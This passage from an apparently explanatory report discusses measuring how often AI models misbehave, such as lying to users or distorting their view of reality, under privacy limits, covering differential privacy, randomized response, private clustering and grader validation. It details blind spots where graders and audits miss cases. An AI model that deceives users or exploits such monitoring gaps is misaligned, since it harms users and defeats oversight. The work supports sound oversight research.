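|---|---|
| One total, each user counts once, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 1.4 |
| One total, each user counts up to 20 times, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 28 |
| Twenty behaviors sharing a total $\varepsilon$ of 1 | 28 for each |
| One total, each user counts once, $\varepsilon = 0.04$ | 35 |
| Case counts from the Neyman audit, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 910 |
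| Every conversation's label, separately, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 960 |

The noise in the audit is so large because each case found in unflagged traffic carries a weight of 644, which turns noise of 1.4 in the number found into about 910 in the estimate. The developer can add less noise if nobody outside the audit knows which conversations the auditors read, because each unflagged conversation has only a 1 in 644 chance of selection and that uncertainty provides much of the protection. With the standard allowance for random sampling, the added standard error falls to about 130, which is still larger than the audit's own standard error.

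### Randomizing each label

The last row of the table uses randomized response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys on embarrassing subjects. A respondent used a random device to decide whether to answer a question or its opposite, so the interviewer could not tell which of the two a "yes" answered.

For a grader's labels at $\varepsilon = 1$, the system keeps each label with a probability of 73.1% and reverses it otherwise. The randomized labels therefore behave like those of a grader with 73.1% sensitivity and a 26.9% false-positive rate, and the Rogan-Gladen formula corrects the count:

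$$\hat\pi = \frac{r-0.269}{0.731-0.269}$$

Here $r$ is the share of labels that are positive after randomization. The randomization's error rates are known exactly, unlike a real grader's, so no one has to measure them. But the 100 bad conversations add only about 46 positive labels to roughly 269,000, and the random reversals alone give the total a standard deviation of 443. Dividing 443 by 0.462 gives a standard error of 960 for the estimated number of bad conversations, nearly ten times the true count.

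To reduce the standard error to 50, the developer would have to raise $\varepsilon$ to about 6. One person's label could then make a result 400 times as likely, so the privacy protection would be weak. A standard error of 960 would matter little for a behavior that occurs in 5% of conversations, where the count is 50,000.

Randomizing labels protects users even from whoever collects the labels, so it is useful when the grader runs on the user's own device. A developer that already stores the transcripts gains much less from randomizing and should add noise to the total instead.

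### Private clusters and categories

Adding noise to a total works only when the developer has defined the behavior in advance. To find unexpected behavior, analysts need something like Clio's clusters. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents a differentially private version of Clio. It chooses cluster centers with a private form of k-means, adds noise to the cluster sizes, and skips any cluster whose noisy size is too small. A language model then picks up to five keywords per sampled conversation from a fixed list. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes each cluster's summary from the most common keywords, without access to the conversations.

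As Liu and colleagues strengthened the privacy settings, the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300, and the share of topics that matched those from a non-private version fell from 72% to 8%. Even the strictest setting had a total $\varepsilon$ of about 5, which is much weaker protection than in the running example. The summaries still read well, and a language model chose them over the non-private ones in 62% to 70% of comparisons, so readable summaries are no evidence that a report covers rare topics.

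A newer method, from Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *SHIP*, starts with the questions analysts want to answer. It discovers categories in the data, asks a language model to suggest others that the data may have been too sparse to reveal, and produces a private synthetic table. To survive discovery, a category's noisy count must exceed

$$1+\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If $\sigma$ is 5 and $\delta$ is one in a million, the threshold is about 25. A category of five lies would almost never pass, while one containing all 100 would. But if the developer split the same privacy budget equally over ten attributes with two levels of detail each, the threshold would rise to about 120, and even the category of 100 would pass only 18% of the time.

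The suggested categories help with this problem. On WildChat, the public set of conversations, answers based on SHIP's output recovered 84% to 89% of the reference findings. On synthetic chats at $\varepsilon = 1$, Urania's output recovered 17.7%. The comparison favors SHIP, which Chen and colleagues designed for this kind of question. A language model also can't suggest a category for misbehavior nobody has imagined.

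Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, applied Urania to 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Google's Gemini. They kept the total $\varepsilon$ at or below 0.04, with each conversation as the unit of privacy, and dropped clusters with fewer than 50 conversations. They report that humor and meme formats "did not register" in marketing conversations. That is enough for a survey of popular uses, but for a dangerous behavior, readers would need an upper limit on its rate.

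### When nobody can read the unflagged conversations

Privacy noise has a known size, so analysts can include it in a confidence interval. They can't account for a ban on reading random unflagged conversations this way, because if people may read only flagged conversations, the data look the same however many cases the grader missed.

*Who's in Charge?* shows how hard validation becomes under privacy limits. The study covered 1,499,397 Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, and no one read their raw text. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out conversations that seemed irrelevant. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 110,233 as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales. The most common severe risk, distorting a user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of all conversations, or about 1,140.

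To check the ratings, one person labeled 50 English conversations that users had submitted as feedback, with apparently severe cases deliberately overrepresented. Opus matched the person exactly on 74% of the 350 labels across the seven scales and was within one level on 96%. The 96% figure is weak evidence of accuracy, because a grader that rated everything "mild" would be within one level except when the person chose "severe". Fifty conversations are also too few to establish a false-positive rate near 0.076%. With no false positives on 50 innocent conversations, the rule of three would still allow a rate of 6%.

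The researchers tested the screener on 5,000 feedback conversations. It removed 12% of those that Opus rated moderate or severe on any scale. Because Opus supplied the reference labels, the test could not count cases that both models missed. In the main study, the screener removed about 1.39 million conversations. If one in 2,000 of them contained a severe distortion, the number of severe cases would rise by nearly 700, or 61%. To rule out a rate that high, people would have to read about 6,000 randomly chosen screened-out conversations and find no severe cases.

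For rarer outcomes, such as users acting on false beliefs, the researchers adjusted the grader's prompts until its ratings matched their own judgments on a handful of examples. They argue that a grader prone to false alarms would have produced many more detections. This argument limits the false-positive rate, but it can't show that most of the detections are real. They also warn against treating their figures as "high-precision estimates".

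Other developers have published even less about their graders' errors on live traffic. Williams and colleagues, for example, gave no error rates for their ChatGPT graders. In Anthropic's original work on Clio, people checked more directly, by reviewing 100 random conversations and 100 flagged for possible harm, along with their summaries. The summaries were accurate for 93% of the random conversations and 98% of the flagged ones. A hundred random conversations are far too few to find rare misbehavior, but the check shows that a company can let authorized staff read some conversations.

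### Workarounds and their biases

Asking users for permission gives reviewers complete transcripts, but people who consent may differ from those who don't. If users with a bad conversation were half as likely to consent as others, the estimated rate would be about half the true one. Reading more conversations would narrow the interval but wouldn't remove this bias. Feedback data is also unrepresentative. Users can't report lies they don't notice, and the screener in *Who's in Charge?* kept 21.6% of feedback conversations but only 7.35% of random traffic.

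The study used feedback data for its year-long trends because Anthropic keeps it longer than ordinary conversations. Deletion rules also limit what a developer can measure later, since it can't run a new grader on transcripts that no longer exist. The measured risks rose during the year, but the researchers could not rule out that a change in who was giving feedback caused the rise.

Redacted transcripts can come from a random sample, which avoids the bias of consent. But redaction may remove evidence that reviewers need, such as the source that a model claims to have found. If it removed that evidence from 30 of the 100 bad conversations, reviewers would miss those 30. Reviewers should be able to mark a transcript as impossible to judge, and the developer should publish how often they do. Machine summaries lose even more. Tamkin and colleagues found that summaries of long conversations sometimes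 left out some of the user's requests.

Anyone can audit public chat data, but its traffic differs from Claude's. In Clio's analysis, WildChat contained many requests for image-generation prompts, and LMSYS-Chat-1M contained more attempts to test a model's limits. Coding was common in all three, but the other main uses differed. Reusing error rates measured on public data is therefore risky, because a small difference in the false-positive rate can cause an error larger than the corrected count.

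Comparing two graders can reveal some cases that one of them missed, without anyone reading the conversations. Tamkin and colleagues compared Claude's concern scores with Anthropic's safety classifiers, cluster by cluster. In one cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes, the classifiers had flagged only 31% of conversations. This is a good way to find weak spots, but it can't find behavior that both graders miss.

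Reviewing transcripts in a secure room biases the estimate least. A few authorized people read randomly selected transcripts on controlled computers, and only their verdicts leave the room. Reading the 1,537 unflagged conversations in the Neyman audit would take about 77 hours at three minutes each. The estimate still covers only the traffic that reviewers can sample. Anthropic's published Clio analyses, for example, exclude business customers. If those customers use the model differently, its misbehavior rate in their conversations could be much higher or lower.

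### Strict limits or wider access

Strict limits on reading conversations can improve the estimate if they keep users from changing their behavior. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that some people may find even Clio invasive. If users knew that staff might read random conversations, they could move sensitive ones to temporary chats or exempt accounts. If 40 of the 100 bad conversations moved out of the sampled traffic, the measured rate would fall by about 40% even though the model had not improved. A small audit also limits the number of missed cases only weakly. Finding none in 1,537 unflagged conversations is still consistent with about 1,930 among all unflagged conversations.

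Without an audit of unflagged samples, the data put no useful limit on how many cases the grader missed. Even a small audit would probably find a missed case if the grader had missed 900 instead of 10. Wider access gives a better estimate unless it drives a large share of the misbehavior out of the sample. Strict limits on access do less harm when the developer only wants to track confirmed flags over time, although the developer would still not notice a new kind of misbehavior that the grader misses.

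Outside researchers face tighter limits than a company's own staff. Annamalai and colleagues report that in August 2026 Anthropic presented a pilot program letting outside researchers study Claude usage through Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. With this access, researchers can investigate new questions, but they can't learn from cluster summaries how many bad conversations the grader missed. To find out, someone independent would need to read a random sample of unflagged transcripts, perhaps in the company's own review room.
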